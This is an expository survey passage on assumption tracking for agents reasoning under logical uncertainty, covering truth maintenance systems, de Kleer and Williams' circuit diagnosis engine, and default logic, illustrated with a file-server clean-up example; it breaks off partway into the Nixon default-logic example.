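# Assumption tracking for agents that must act without proof: truth maintenance, default logic and circumscription

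## The problem of acting without a proof

Assumption tracking is a group of methods in artificial intelligence for reasoning from statements that have not been proved. The program marks these statements as assumptions, records which conclusions depend on them, and withdraws those conclusions if an assumption turns out to be false. Computer scientists developed the best-known versions between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s. The methods are relevant to agents, which are programs that choose their own actions, because an agent often has to act before it has finished working out whether the action is safe.

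Suppose an agent looks after a company's file server. In ten minutes the disk will be full and the order database will stop. The agent has a clean-up program that would free enough space, the program's complete source code, and a list of every file on the disk. It does not have a proof that the program deletes only temporary files, and producing one by tracing every path through the code would take hours. If the agent runs the program now, it may destroy customer records, but if it waits for the proof, the company will lose orders.

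This agent has the source code and the file list, which together determine what the program will do, but it has not had time to work out the answer.

### Logical uncertainty

Researchers call this problem logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows rather than about facts one has not yet observed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose algorithm an onlooker knows but whose output the onlooker cannot predict. The input may have come from a coin toss that the onlooker did not see, in which case the onlooker has to look at the coin. Or the algorithm may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the onlooker could work out without observing anything more.

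Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a similar example in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Their box contains a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated device that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly which machine is in the box and still be unable to tell where the ball will come out. Soares and Fallenstein count almost all practical reasoning as logically uncertain, including any attempt to predict the effects of running a piece of software. More computing power would reduce the problem but not remove it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical puzzles about agents that are part of the world they act on, this is because such an agent is smaller than its world and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

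Under standard probability theory, the agent cannot give "the program is harmless" a probability of, say, 95% and weigh the risk against the lost orders. The theory requires that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Let H stand for "the program is harmless" and S for the source code and the file list, of which the agent is certain, so that P(S) = 1. The program is deterministic, so S implies either H or its negation. If S implies H, then P(H) must be at least P(S), which is 1. If S implies the negation of H, then the negation must have probability 1 and H must have probability 0.

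Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point about the digits of π. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, and a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. They trace recognition of the difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The difficulty arises because the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

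One repair is to enforce the inequality only after the reasoner has proved the implication. This lets the file-server agent assign 95%, but gives it no reason to prefer 95% to 40%. Garrabrant and colleagues provide an algorithm that fills this gap in theory, but they acknowledge that it is impractical and does not decide what to think about. A decision-maker must also decide that, because time spent tracing code leaves less time to act before the disk fills. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) lists as a future goal a complete decision theory that accounts for the resources that reasoning uses.

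### Assumptions, retraction and nonmonotonic reasoning

Classical AI took another route. Instead of grading an unproved statement, the agent adopts it provisionally and remembers having done so.

People often act on conclusions they have not proved. A traveller reads the departures list at an airport and sees a flight to Lisbon at seven in the morning but none that evening. She concludes that there is no evening flight and that she needs a hotel, so she books a room for the night. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that the list is complete. An assumption is a statement that she uses without proof and can withdraw. When a clerk mentions an extra evening flight, she withdraws the assumption and both conclusions. She still believes there is a seven o'clock flight, because that belief comes from an entry on the list and does not depend on the list being complete.

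Retraction means withdrawing an assumption and the conclusions that depend only on it. A conclusion that has other support is kept. For example, if the traveller also had a breakfast meeting near the airport, she would still need the hotel.

The traveller's reasoning is nonmonotonic, which means that new information can remove earlier conclusions. She learned one new fact and gave up two beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes deductive consequence as monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. A mathematician who adds an axiom therefore keeps every theorem already proved.

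Three classical methods let a machine reason from assumptions it has not proved. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) introduced the assumption-based truth maintenance system (ATMS), which records the assumptions behind each inference that a separate problem solver draws. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules of the form "if the agent believes A, and B is consistent with what it believes, conclude C". John McCarthy's circumscription has the agent accept whatever holds in every situation that fits the known facts and contains as few exceptions as possible.

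For example, the file-server agent might have checked the whole clean-up program except one subroutine, which builds the name of the folder to empty. If the name were blank, the program would empty the entire disk. The agent assumes that the subroutine never returns a blank name, concludes that the program is harmless, and prepares to run it while it keeps tracing the subroutine. If it finds an input that yields a blank name, it should retract "the program is harmless" but keep "the program would free enough space", which it established separately.

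### Omniscience in the classical methods

The classical formalisms suit the traveller much better than the agent. She changed her mind because somebody told her something, whereas the agent revises its conclusions because it has reasoned for longer, without new information from outside.

In *Logic for a Lifetime*, Perlis (1994) described a "standard model" of nonmonotonic reasoning that alternates between two phases. In one, the reasoner instantly holds every conclusion that its current premises support. In the other, new data arrive, and a truth maintenance system removes any conclusion that has lost its support. The model therefore assumes logical omniscience, as probability theory does. Perlis noted that such a reasoner believes Fermat's Last Theorem simply because it follows from the premises.

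An agent might use the default rule "if it is consistent with my beliefs that the program is harmless, conclude that it is harmless". If the program would wipe the disk, that harm follows from the source code, so harmlessness is inconsistent with the agent's beliefs and the rule does not apply. An omniscient agent would never draw the false conclusion and would have nothing to retract. A real agent cannot carry out the consistency check, because it would have to work out whether the program is harmful, which it had no time to do. It can establish only that it has found no contradiction yet, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly it has searched.

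Perlis reports that defenders of the formalisms compare an ideal reasoner to the ideal gas laws. Those laws describe no actual gas, but physicists learn a good deal about real gases from them, and an ideal reasoner might serve as a similar yardstick. Perlis was not persuaded, because deciding which of two conflicting statements to trust takes ordinary reasoning, so inference cannot pause while a separate module repairs the beliefs. The file-server case adds the simpler objection that all of the danger lies in the interval between making an assumption and finding out that it is false, and an omniscient reasoner with access to the source code has no such interval.

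This criticism applies less to the ATMS than to default logic and circumscription, because the ATMS records the inferences a problem solver has made and doesn't require all of them to have been made. It therefore cannot flag a contradiction that the problem solver has not reached.

### Two research traditions

The gap has a historical explanation. The founders of nonmonotonic reasoning wanted machines with common sense. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the frame problem, the problem of working out which conditions an event leaves unchanged, and saw that a program must presume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Truth maintenance grew out of search, where a problem solver tries one set of choices after another and should not repeat work. Neither line of work was mainly about an agent that knows a program's code and cannot foresee its behaviour.

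Logicians and philosophers touched on that worry early. Soares and Fallenstein cite work from 1955 and 1964 on probabilities for logical sentences. The problem became a research subject in its own right much later, in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how to design agents that reason reliably and behave as intended. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, led much of this work from 2014 onward. In an abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein wrote that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

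No published proposal appears to use an ATMS, default logic or circumscription in a logically uncertain agent of the kind MIRI studied, though several pieces of work come close.

The earliest is step-logic, from Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*. A step-logic agent has a finite set of beliefs at each tick of a clock, always including what time it is. At step i it applies its rules to its beliefs from step i − 1. Its default rule is roughly "if the time is i, and I did not know P at time i − 1, conclude not-P". The rule refers to the previous step because checking what one does not know takes time and the result is itself a new belief. Beliefs do not automatically carry over to the next step, which gives the agent a simple form of retraction. The agent can also notice a contradiction when it arises and repair it.

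This reasoner takes time to think and changes its mind as a result. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis even considered a version of the file-server problem, in which Dudley must rescue Nell from an oncoming train and every second of planning leaves him one second less to act, but they did not solve it. Their default rule shows why it is hard. An agent that has only just started tracing the program has not yet derived that the program deletes customer records, so the rule permits it to conclude that the records are safe. Step-logic lets the agent retract this conclusion later, but the rule gives it no reason to keep looking before it acts.

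In work on agent foundations, Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a limited reasoner could entertain any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discard it once it finds a contradiction. An ATMS treats sets of assumptions in much the same way. But Soares and Fallenstein offer the idea as part of an open problem about probabilities and do not develop it into a method for tracking which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

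The nearest proposal from AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). It proposes treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relationship. In one example, a small logic circuit receives random inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of two gates gives 1. If everything is treated as independent, each gate gives 1 with estimated probability 3/8, so the output is 1 with estimated probability (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. But the gates share an input, and taking that into account lowers the estimate to 2/8, or 25%. The estimate changes because someone noticed an existing feature of the circuit, without any new observation.

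This amounts to retraction under logical uncertainty, and Christiano and colleagues call such reasoning "defeasible", the philosophical term for reasoning that further information can overturn. They also warn that the resulting probabilities don't account for the chance that someone will later overturn an independence assumption. They cite no work on the ATMS, default logic or circumscription. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) extends the project by proposing that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors easily. This is also a condition on estimates and doesn't provide a way to record assumptions.

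*NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, cites the truth maintenance literature as a foundation. It withdraws premises such as a supplier's certification or an approved budget. These facts change in the world, as the traveller's flight schedule did, and the agent learns of the change from outside.

### Four questions for each case

Whether assumption tracking would make an agent's decisions safer therefore remains open, and the answer may differ from one situation to the next. Four questions help to settle it in a given case:

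1. Does the agent know what its conclusion rests on?
2. Does it choose well between rival sets of assumptions?
3. Does it discover a false assumption before the assumption does harm?
4. Can it afford the computation?

An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. An agent with perfect records knows that "the program is harmless" depends on the folder-name subroutine, and it can retract that conclusion as soon as it finds the fault. If it has already run the program, the records are of little use, because retracting a belief does not restore deleted files. Whether the agent finds the fault early depends on whether it keeps checking its assumptions and checks the dangerous ones first.

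Even with good records, an agent must decide which belief to give up when its beliefs conflict. Almeida and Casals (2026) adapt a small example in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of research on belief change. John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots, so Massaguassú must be in Portugal. We then learn that Massaguassú is not a country and that it is in Brazil. The five original statements cannot all be true, but logic alone does not determine which is false. Pedro's birthplace might be wrong, or the two men might not be compatriots. The file-server agent faces the same choice if a test run contradicts its analysis, because the fault may lie in the assumption about the subroutine, in the file list or in the test.

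The theoretical results on computation are discouraging. *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, an account of the philosopher John Pollock's automated reasoner, notes a problem that Reiter and David Israel both pointed out in 1980. In a logic as rich as first-order logic, which has "all" and "some" as well as "and" and "not", no program can in general list exactly the conclusions that defeasible reasoning warrants. Narrower tasks are also hard. Almeida and Casals report that belief revision under the AGM framework, the dominant theory of how a rational agent should change its beliefs, is generally co-NP-complete. In practice, this means that every known exact method can become hopelessly slow as the number of statements grows. Almeida and Casals therefore think the older systems deserve another look, because their designers had to make them run on real machines. An agent with ten minutes left would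 still have to spend some of the time it needs for tracing the code on record-keeping.

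## Finding a faulty circuit part with an ATMS

A technician repairing a circuit board can start by assuming that every part works. That assumption and the inputs determine what each output should be. If an output is wrong, at least one part is faulty, and the technician has to find out which. Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, had written a troubleshooting program of this kind in the 1970s, and the experience shaped his assumption-based truth maintenance system.

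The task suits an ATMS unusually well. Each part has one assumption, so the assumptions are easy to list, and a meter reading can show that some of them are false.

### Justifications and labels

*An Assumption-Based TMS* splits a reasoning program into a problem solver and an ATMS. The problem solver holds all the knowledge of the subject. For circuits, it contains the rule that a multiplier's output is the product of its inputs, and it does the arithmetic. The ATMS treats a statement such as "the output is 12" as a single symbol with no internal structure, and it works out which symbols follow from which assumptions.

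Whenever the problem solver draws an inference, it sends the ATMS a justification, which lists the statements it started from and the statement it concluded. If it concludes y = 0 from x + y = 1 and x = 1, the ATMS records that those two equations together support y = 0, without checking the algebra.

A justification covers only one step, so finding out what a statement ultimately depends on could mean tracing back through hundreds of justifications. The ATMS avoids this by giving every statement a label that lists the environments, or sets of assumptions, from which it follows. Some environments turn out to be contradictory. The ATMS stores the smallest of these as nogoods and can ignore every larger set that contains one.

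De Kleer requires each label to have four properties:

- It is sound, so the statement really does follow from every environment listed.
- It is complete, so every consistent environment that yields the statement contains one of those listed.
- It is consistent, so no listed environment is contradictory.
- It is minimal, so no listed environment contains another.

To tell whether a statement holds under a given set of assumptions, the program checks whether that set contains one of the environments listed in the statement's label. If a statement needs no assumptions, its label contains the empty set, which is different from a label with nothing in it, where the statement has no known support.

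For the file-server agent, the label of "the program is harmless" would contain the environment {the subroutine never returns a blank name}. The label of "the program would free enough space" would contain the empty set, because the agent established that separately. The agent could therefore see from the labels that only the first conclusion was at risk.

An ATMS can keep many consistent sets of beliefs at once, including sets that contradict one another, while Jon Doyle's earlier truth maintenance system kept only one at a time. This matters in diagnosis, where the program has to compare several explanations that cannot all be true.

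### Updating a label

*An Assumption-Based TMS* works through the inference to y = 0 with five assumptions, A to E. The statement x + y = 1 has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}, so it holds if A and B are true, or if B, C and D are true. The statement x = 1 has the label {A, C}, {D, E}. The set {A, B, E} is a nogood.

Since y = 0 needs both statements, an environment for it has to support both. The ATMS takes one environment from each label and merges them, in every combination:

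| From x + y = 1 | From x = 1 | Merged set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Keep |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | Drop, contains the nogood {A, B, E} |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | Drop, contains {A, B, C} |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Keep |

The label of y = 0 is therefore {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E}. If other statements depend on y = 0, the ATMS updates their labels in the same way and continues until no label changes. The process always ends because there are finitely many assumptions.

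The ATMS also handles retraction by updating labels. Suppose the problem solver later derives a contradiction from D and E. The ATMS records {D, E} as a nogood and deletes every environment that contains it. This removes {D, E} from the label of x = 1 and {B, C, D, E} from the label of y = 0. Both statements still have support, x = 1 from {A, C} and y = 0 from {A, B, C}. If A and C also turned out to contradict each other, both labels would be empty.

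A problem solver may also need to withdraw an inference instead of an assumption. De Kleer recommends preparing for this by adding an extra assumption to the justification, roughly "this inference is good", which the problem solver can later contradict. Deleting the justification itself is possible but very slow, because a nogood may have depended on it, and undoing a nogood can change the label of every statement in the database.

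So an agent with an ATMS can identify the assumptions its conclusion rests on, provided that somebody has entered them.

### A circuit with one wrong output

In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) used the ATMS to build a program called the General Diagnostic Engine, which they illustrated with a small circuit. They corrected the paper in 2006.

The circuit has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. Each multiplier receives a 2 and a 3, so each should output 6. The three outputs are X, Y and Z, respectively. A1 adds X and Y to give F, and A2 adds Y and Z to give G, so F and G should both be 12. The technician measures F and gets 10, then measures G and gets 12.

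The engine assumes that each of the five parts works. It needs no description of how a part might fail. It calculates values from the readings and the parts' rules, and labels each value with the parts it assumed were working. When it calculates two different values for the same point, the parts used in the two calculations cannot all be working. De Kleer and Williams call such a set of parts a conflict, which in ATMS terms is a nogood.

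The first conflict involves A1, M1 and M2. If M1 and M2 work, X and Y are both 6, and if A1 works too, F is 12. The reading was 10, so at least one of the three is faulty.

G has the value the design predicts, but this doesn't prove that A2, M2 and M3 all work. The engine finds a second conflict by reasoning backwards from F. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 also works, Y must be 10 − 6 = 4. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 works, G is 4 + 6 = 10. But G was 12, so at least one of A1, A2, M1 and M3 is faulty. The engine can work backwards through an adder, even though no signal travels that way, because the rule F = X + Y constrains all three values.

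A candidate is a set of parts whose failure would account for every conflict, so it must include at least one part from each. De Kleer and Williams write candidates in square brackets and build them up one conflict at a time. Before any conflict, the smallest candidate is the empty one, in which nothing is faulty. The first conflict replaces it with [A1], [M1] and [M2]. [A1] and [M1] also account for the second conflict, but [M2] does not, so the engine extends it with each part of that conflict in turn. This gives [A1, M2], [A2, M2], [M1, M2] and [M2, M3]. The first and third are redundant because A1 alone and M1 alone are enough. Four minimal candidates remain: [A1], [M1], [A2, M2] and [M2, M3].

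Five parts give 32 possible combinations of working and faulty parts. The four minimal candidates summarise those still possible, which are the candidates themselves and any combination made by adding faults to one of them.

### Choosing the next measurement

The technician can now measure X, Y or Z. The engine uses the probability of each candidate to choose between them. It starts from the probability that each part fails, which might come from the manufacturer, and treats failures as independent. A candidate's initial probability is the product of the failure probabilities of the parts it includes and the success probabilities of the rest. If a reading rules out a candidate, the engine sets that candidate's probability to zero and rescales the others.

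A good measurement leaves as little uncertainty as possible about which candidate is right. De Kleer and Williams measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. They use it because a search that halves the possibilities at each step takes about log(1/p) steps to find a candidate of probability p. A candidate with probability 1/8, for example, takes three steps. Entropy is the average number of steps.

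For each point it could measure, the engine works out the expected entropy afterwards, and it recommends the point where this is lowest. It looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing whole sequences of measurements would take too long. The calculation reduces to a cost for each point x:

cost(x) = 1 + Σ p(x = v) ln p(x = v) + p(U) ln m

The sum runs over the m values that x might take, and U is the set of candidates that predict no value for x. A score of 1 means the measurement would give no information, and lower scores are better.

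An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. For a chain of inverters, this rule gives the result a technician would expect. If the chain's final output is wrong and all the inverters are equally reliable, the best place to measure is the middle. If the first inverter is more likely to fail than the others, the best place is closer to it.

In the example circuit, the two most likely candidates after measuring F and G are [A1] and [M1]. If only A1 is faulty, X is 6. If only M1 is faulty, X must be 4, because Y is 6 and F was 10. These outcomes are about equally likely, so the sum for X is close to 2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69, and its cost is about 0.31. Including the less likely candidates gives a cost of 0.28. Both [A1] and [M1] predict that Y and Z are 6, so measuring Y (cost 0.94) or Z (cost 0.97) would hardly distinguish between them.

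### A run with two faults

De Kleer and Williams traced how the engine handles a case in which M2 and A2 are both faulty. M2's output is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high, so the errors cancel at G and G looks right. Each part fails with probability 0.01.

| Reading | Leading candidates afterwards | Recommended next |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fault, 0.951 | F or G |
| F = 10 | [A1], [M1] and [M2], 0.323 each | G |
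| G = 12 | [A1] and [M1], 0.478 each | X |
| X = 6 | [A1], 0.942 | Y |
| Y = 4 | [A2, M2] and [M2, M3], about equal | Z |
| Z = 6 | [A2, M2], 0.970 | Nothing left to measure |

The first row already shows how small risks add up, since five parts that each work with probability 0.99 all work with probability 0.951.

After the first reading, the engine chose to measure G next, though it scored only slightly better than Y (0.28 against 0.34, where lower is better). Measuring Y would have exposed the fault in M2 immediately. At G the two errors cancelled, and the reading of 12 removed [M2] from the list of single faults. The reading X = 6 then removed [M1]. That left [A1] with a probability of 0.942 and six pairs of faults with about 0.0095 each.

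A1 was working correctly. This emerged only because the engine went on to measure Y, even though the measurement's score of 0.90 meant it was expected to provide very little information. The reading of 4 showed that M2 was faulty, together with A2 or M3. If the second fault had been in M3, Z would have been 8, so the reading Z = 6 pointed to A2. The remaining 3% covers cases in which a third part is also faulty but happened to give the right value on these inputs.

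The engine calculated the figure of 0.942 correctly. If its assumptions about failures are right, about 94 out of a hundred circuits with these three readings have a single fault in A1, and this circuit was one of the other six. De Kleer and Williams chose the fault as an illustration and describe it as unusual because the two effects cancel, so the run doesn't show how often such a program would be wrong.

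De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9, and that the threshold should be higher if a wrong diagnosis would be serious. With a threshold of 0.9, the technician would have stopped after measuring X, replaced a working adder and left both faulty parts in the circuit. On a workbench this would waste an adder and a few minutes, because a retest would show F still at 10. If the circuit controlled a machine that restarted as soon as the technician logged the repair, the mistake might go unnoticed until it caused damage.

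The score of 0.90 is also a poor guide to whether measuring Y was worthwhile, because it is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty and not harm. Two of the six pairs, [A2, M2] and [M2, M3], do not include A1. Their combined probability is about 0.019, and both predict Y = 4. If replacing the wrong part costs a thousand times as much as taking a reading, measuring Y saves on average about nineteen times what it costs. To act safely, an agent would have to consider the size of the possible loss when choosing what to check, and the engine's formula does not include it.

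Raising the threshold to 0.95 would have prevented the mistake in this run, but the probability depends on choices in the model, such as how to treat a candidate that makes no prediction about a reading. In the full version of the engine's rule, all 16 possible values are equally likely under such a candidate, so it becomes less probable relative to any candidate that predicted the reading correctly. De Kleer and Williams recommend a simpler version without this penalty, and their published probabilities match it. Each of the six pairs had failed to predict a reading that [A1] predicted correctly, so under the full rule [A1] would have reached about 0.996 after X, and even a threshold of 0.99 would not have prevented the mistake.

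Another choice is to treat failures as independent. Suppose M2 and A2 shared a power supply, so that one in ten failures of either part affected both. The probability of [A1] after measuring X would then be about 0.87. De Kleer and Williams say the method could handle dependent failures, but only with much more data.

The labels record which parts each calculation assumes are working. The engine also assumes that parts fail independently, that measuring a point does not disturb the circuit, and that faults do not come and go. The labels omit these three assumptions, so the ATMS cannot retract one that turns out to be false.

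Earlier diagnostic programs had a more serious version of this problem because they assumed that only one part was faulty. Under that assumption, the faulty part must belong to every conflict. After the reading of X, A1 is the only part in every conflict, so such a program would have concluded with certainty that A1 was faulty. The General Diagnostic Engine dropped the single-fault assumption and used failure probabilities to treat double faults as unlikely rather than impossible.

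### When the engine misses an inference

In that run, the engine had drawn the conclusions its rules allowed, and only a meter could supply the value of Y. The file-server agent, by contrast, lacks time to reason.

The engine can run into this problem too. De Kleer and Williams acknowledge that inference is usually incomplete in practice. In their example, the program may have a rule for calculating an inverter's output from its input but no rule for the reverse. If the technician measures an output of 1, the input should be 0, but the program does not draw that conclusion and so does not suggest measuring the input to check. The program may also be unable to express a conclusion it needs. For example, the engine can store that x is 2, but not that x is not 1. De Kleer and Williams say that both gaps could be closed, but only with a prohibitive amount of computation. For some analogue circuits,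 exact predictions would require solving equations for which no general method exists.

If the engine misses a derivation, it can also miss a conflict. Suppose the adders in the example had rules that ran only from inputs to output. The engine would not derive Y = 4 from F = 10, so it would not predict G = 10. It would miss the second conflict and keep [M2] as a candidate, even though a fault in M2 alone cannot explain the readings.

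De Kleer and Williams point out that the engine never eliminates a candidate by mistake in this way, but only fails to eliminate some that it should. For a technician, a list of candidates that is too long is the safer error. It would even have helped in the run with two faults, because with forward-only adders, [M2] would have been as likely as [A1] after the reading of X, and the engine would have had a good reason to measure Y.

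Missing a contradiction is dangerous for an agent that is about to act on a conclusion, because it leaves an environment in the conclusion's label that should not be there. Until the file-server agent traces the path that yields a blank name, its assumption about the subroutine stays in the label of "the program is harmless", and the conclusion seems well supported.

This does not break any of the guarantees, because a label is sound, complete, consistent and minimal relative to the justifications that the ATMS has received. Reiter and de Kleer (1987) make the same point about a more general system that returns the simplest hypotheses supporting a conclusion. A hypothesis may be the simplest given what that system has received, even if the reasoner has not yet derived or passed on information that would change the answer.

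Stern, Kalech and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis*, give two examples of false diagnoses caused by missing or non-minimal conflicts. Suppose the true minimal conflicts are {C1, C2} and {C3, C4}. A program that has found only the first might report that C1 alone is faulty, which cannot be right because something in the second conflict must be faulty too. A program can also go wrong if it finds every conflict but doesn't reduce them to minimal ones. If it has {C1, C2, C5} and {C3, C4, C5}, it may report that C5 is faulty, though C5 belongs to neither of the true minimal conflicts.

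The agent needs a way to decide which inference to attempt next and when to stop. The General Diagnostic Engine makes that kind of decision only about measurements. It runs its available inferences, starting with those that depend on the fewest assumptions, and recommends a measurement once they are finished. It does not estimate the chance that more reasoning would reveal another conflict.

The measurement rule might be adapted for this purpose. De Kleer and Williams define the parts of a system broadly enough to include steps in a logical inference, and they list debugging programs among the possible uses. The file-server agent could treat each subroutine as a part and each trace as a measurement, starting with the trace it expected to be most informative. But it would need a failure probability for each subroutine, and nobody publishes those as a manufacturer might for adders. It would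 also need to predict what each trace might show, which takes further reasoning. And since the rule doesn't account for harm, the agent would also have to weigh the damage each subroutine could do.

### The cost of complete labels

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments. Five parts give 32, and a thousand assumptions give a 302-digit number. But *An Assumption-Based TMS* describes the system as practical with a thousand assumptions, because the ATMS stores only the smallest environments for each statement, and because when most environments are contradictory, the contradictions tend to show up in small sets, which rule out the many larger sets that contain them. De Kleer also argued that it is quite hard to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every environment.

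*The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) examines such a problem, which de Kleer had also discussed. The problem has n switches, each on or off, and the statement "an odd number of switches are on". With three switches, the statement holds if all three are on or if exactly one is, which can happen in three ways, so its label has four environments. None of them can be shortened, because changing any single switch changes the answer. With n switches, the label has 2ⁿ⁻¹ environments, each with n assumptions. Thirty switches need only 121 rules to describe, but the label has more than 500 million environments. A truth maintenance system that looks for only one consistent solution can find it in time proportional to n.

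Provan went further and argued that labels grow exponentially for almost all Boolean expressions, which are statements built from "and", "or" and "not". He concluded that an ATMS could not solve even moderately large problems unless someone restructured them first, and that the General Diagnostic Engine was strictly limited in the size of circuit it could analyse.

The "almost all" result is less damaging than it sounds, because it covers Boolean expressions in general, while the basic ATMS accepts only rules in which some statements jointly support one other statement or a contradiction. The result also counts every possible expression equally, and most have no useful structure. Engineers design circuits so that each part interacts with only a few others, and de Kleer and Williams rely on this. They also report that one, two or three faults can usually explain a symptom, so in practice the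 work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of possible faults, though they accept that it can still grow exponentially in the worst case. It is unclear whether the assumptions behind a large computer program are as well separated as the parts of a circuit.

An agent might try to save effort by not keeping labels. Reiter and de Kleer compare two ways of storing information. The program can store justifications as they arrive and work out what a statement depends on only when asked, so updates take little work but answering questions takes a lot. Or it can work everything out in advance, as the ATMS does, which reverses this. The first way seems to suit the file-server agent better, because the agent makes many inferences but mainly needs to know what "the program is harmless" depends on.

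Answering even one question can be hard, because the general problem is NP-hard. As with belief revision, every known exact method can become too slow to use. Selman and Levesque (1990), in *Abductive and Default Reasoning*, asked how much of the difficulty comes from having to list so many answers. They found that producing even one explanation in terms of a given set of assumptions is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any explanation includes a particular hypothesis. They concluded that the ATMS's method of listing every explanation probably cannot be improved upon.

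Restricting the problem helps to some extent. In *Structure-Driven Algorithms for Truth Maintenance*, Dechter studied constraint networks with at most one route between any two points. A system that keeps a single set of beliefs can restore consistency in these networks in time proportional to the size of the database. The ATMS's task still takes exponential time on them, but with a smaller exponent.

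Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the computation. *CATMS* compresses an entire label into a single assumption and compensates by expanding the environments, which preserves most of the speed of answering queries. *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* uses a cost function to decide which environments to explore. Its search grows only polynomially with the number of assumptions, even on problems whose full labels are exponentially large. An agent with little time might use a cost function that gives priority to the most dangerous assumptions, although its results would then depend heavily on the choice of function.

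Many later diagnosis programs avoid computing every conflict. Stern and colleagues describe conflict-directed A*, which proposes a likely candidate, checks it, and looks for a conflict only if the check fails. It finds conflicts with a simpler truth maintenance system that runs in polynomial time but can miss some. Another program, SAFARI, searches partly at random and can handle much larger systems, but it may not return the smallest diagnoses or all of them. Other researchers translate the whole circuit description into a form that is quick to search, but the translation can become exponentially large. Model-based diagnosis became practical enough for use on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft.

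Stern and colleagues also built a program that uses the diagnoses it has found to guide its search for conflicts, and vice versa. Given enough time, it finds every minimal diagnosis. They compared it with conflict-directed A* on standard test circuits, giving each program 30 seconds to find a diagnosis with the fewest possible faults. On a circuit called c432, their program succeeded in 88% of cases and conflict-directed A* in 33%. On c1355, the figures were 9% and 0%. The advantage was greatest when many parts were faulty at once. Their program still ran out of time in most cases on the three hardest circuits.

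A faster method that can miss diagnoses may be reasonable when mistakes do little harm. Rodler (2022), in *How should I compute my candidates?*, compares many diagnosis algorithms and recommends complete ones for critical systems such as aircraft, medical knowledge bases and security software. He also explains why completeness matters for deciding when to stop measuring. When a complete algorithm has ruled out every minimal diagnosis except one, the technician knows that no other minimal diagnosis fits the readings, whereas an incomplete algorithm that returns only one may have missed others.

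## Conflicting rules about Nixon in default logic

The General Diagnostic Engine could rank conflicting explanations of a faulty circuit by probability and request another reading. Default logic has no probabilities, and its best-known example is a conflict that the reasoner cannot settle. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so there are equally good reasons to conclude that he was a pacifist and that he was not.

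Reiter proposed default logic in a 1979 technical report, *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, and published a journal article with the same title in 1980. The Nixon example comes from later work by Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo.

### Default rules and extensions

A default theory is a pair (W, D), where W contains the statements the reasoner treats as certain and D contains default rules. The notation A : B / C means "if the reasoner believes A, and B is consistent with what it believes, conclude C".

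*Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) uses the rule that university professors normally teach. If Jones is a professor, and nothing the reasoner believes implies that she does not teach, the reasoner concludes that she does. Reiter called B the "justification", but "consistency condition" is clearer here because B, unlike the justifications in an ATMS, does not record an inference.

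The hard part of the definition is "what it believes". Checking B against W alone would not be enough, because one rule may add a belief that contradicts the condition of another. The reasoner has to check B against everything it will end up believing, and it does not know what that is until it has applied the rules. Reiter's solution was to guess the final set of beliefs and then test the guess:

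1. Guess a complete set of beliefs, E.
2. Cross out every rule whose consistency condition contradicts E.
3. Starting from W, derive everything that follows by ordinary logic and the remaining rules.
4. If the result is exactly E, then E is an extension.

In symbols, let Cn(U) be the set of all logical consequences of U. For any set of statements S, Γ(S) is the smallest set U that meets three conditions:

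- W ⊆ U
- Cn(U) = U
- If A : B / C is in D, A is in U, and S does not imply ¬B, then C is in U.

E is an extension if and only if it is a fixed point of Γ, meaning that Γ(E) = E.

The fourth step rules out beliefs that have no support. Suppose W is empty and the only rule is "if it is consistent that the shop is open, conclude that the lights are on". A reasoner might believe, for no reason, that the shop is closed. The rule would then not apply, and the reasoner's beliefs would be consistent and break no rule. But when the reasoner starts again from W with the rule crossed out, it cannot derive that the shop is closed, so this set of beliefs is not an extension.

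### The two extensions

In the Nixon example, W contains "Nixon is a Quaker" and "Nixon is a Republican". D contains two rules:

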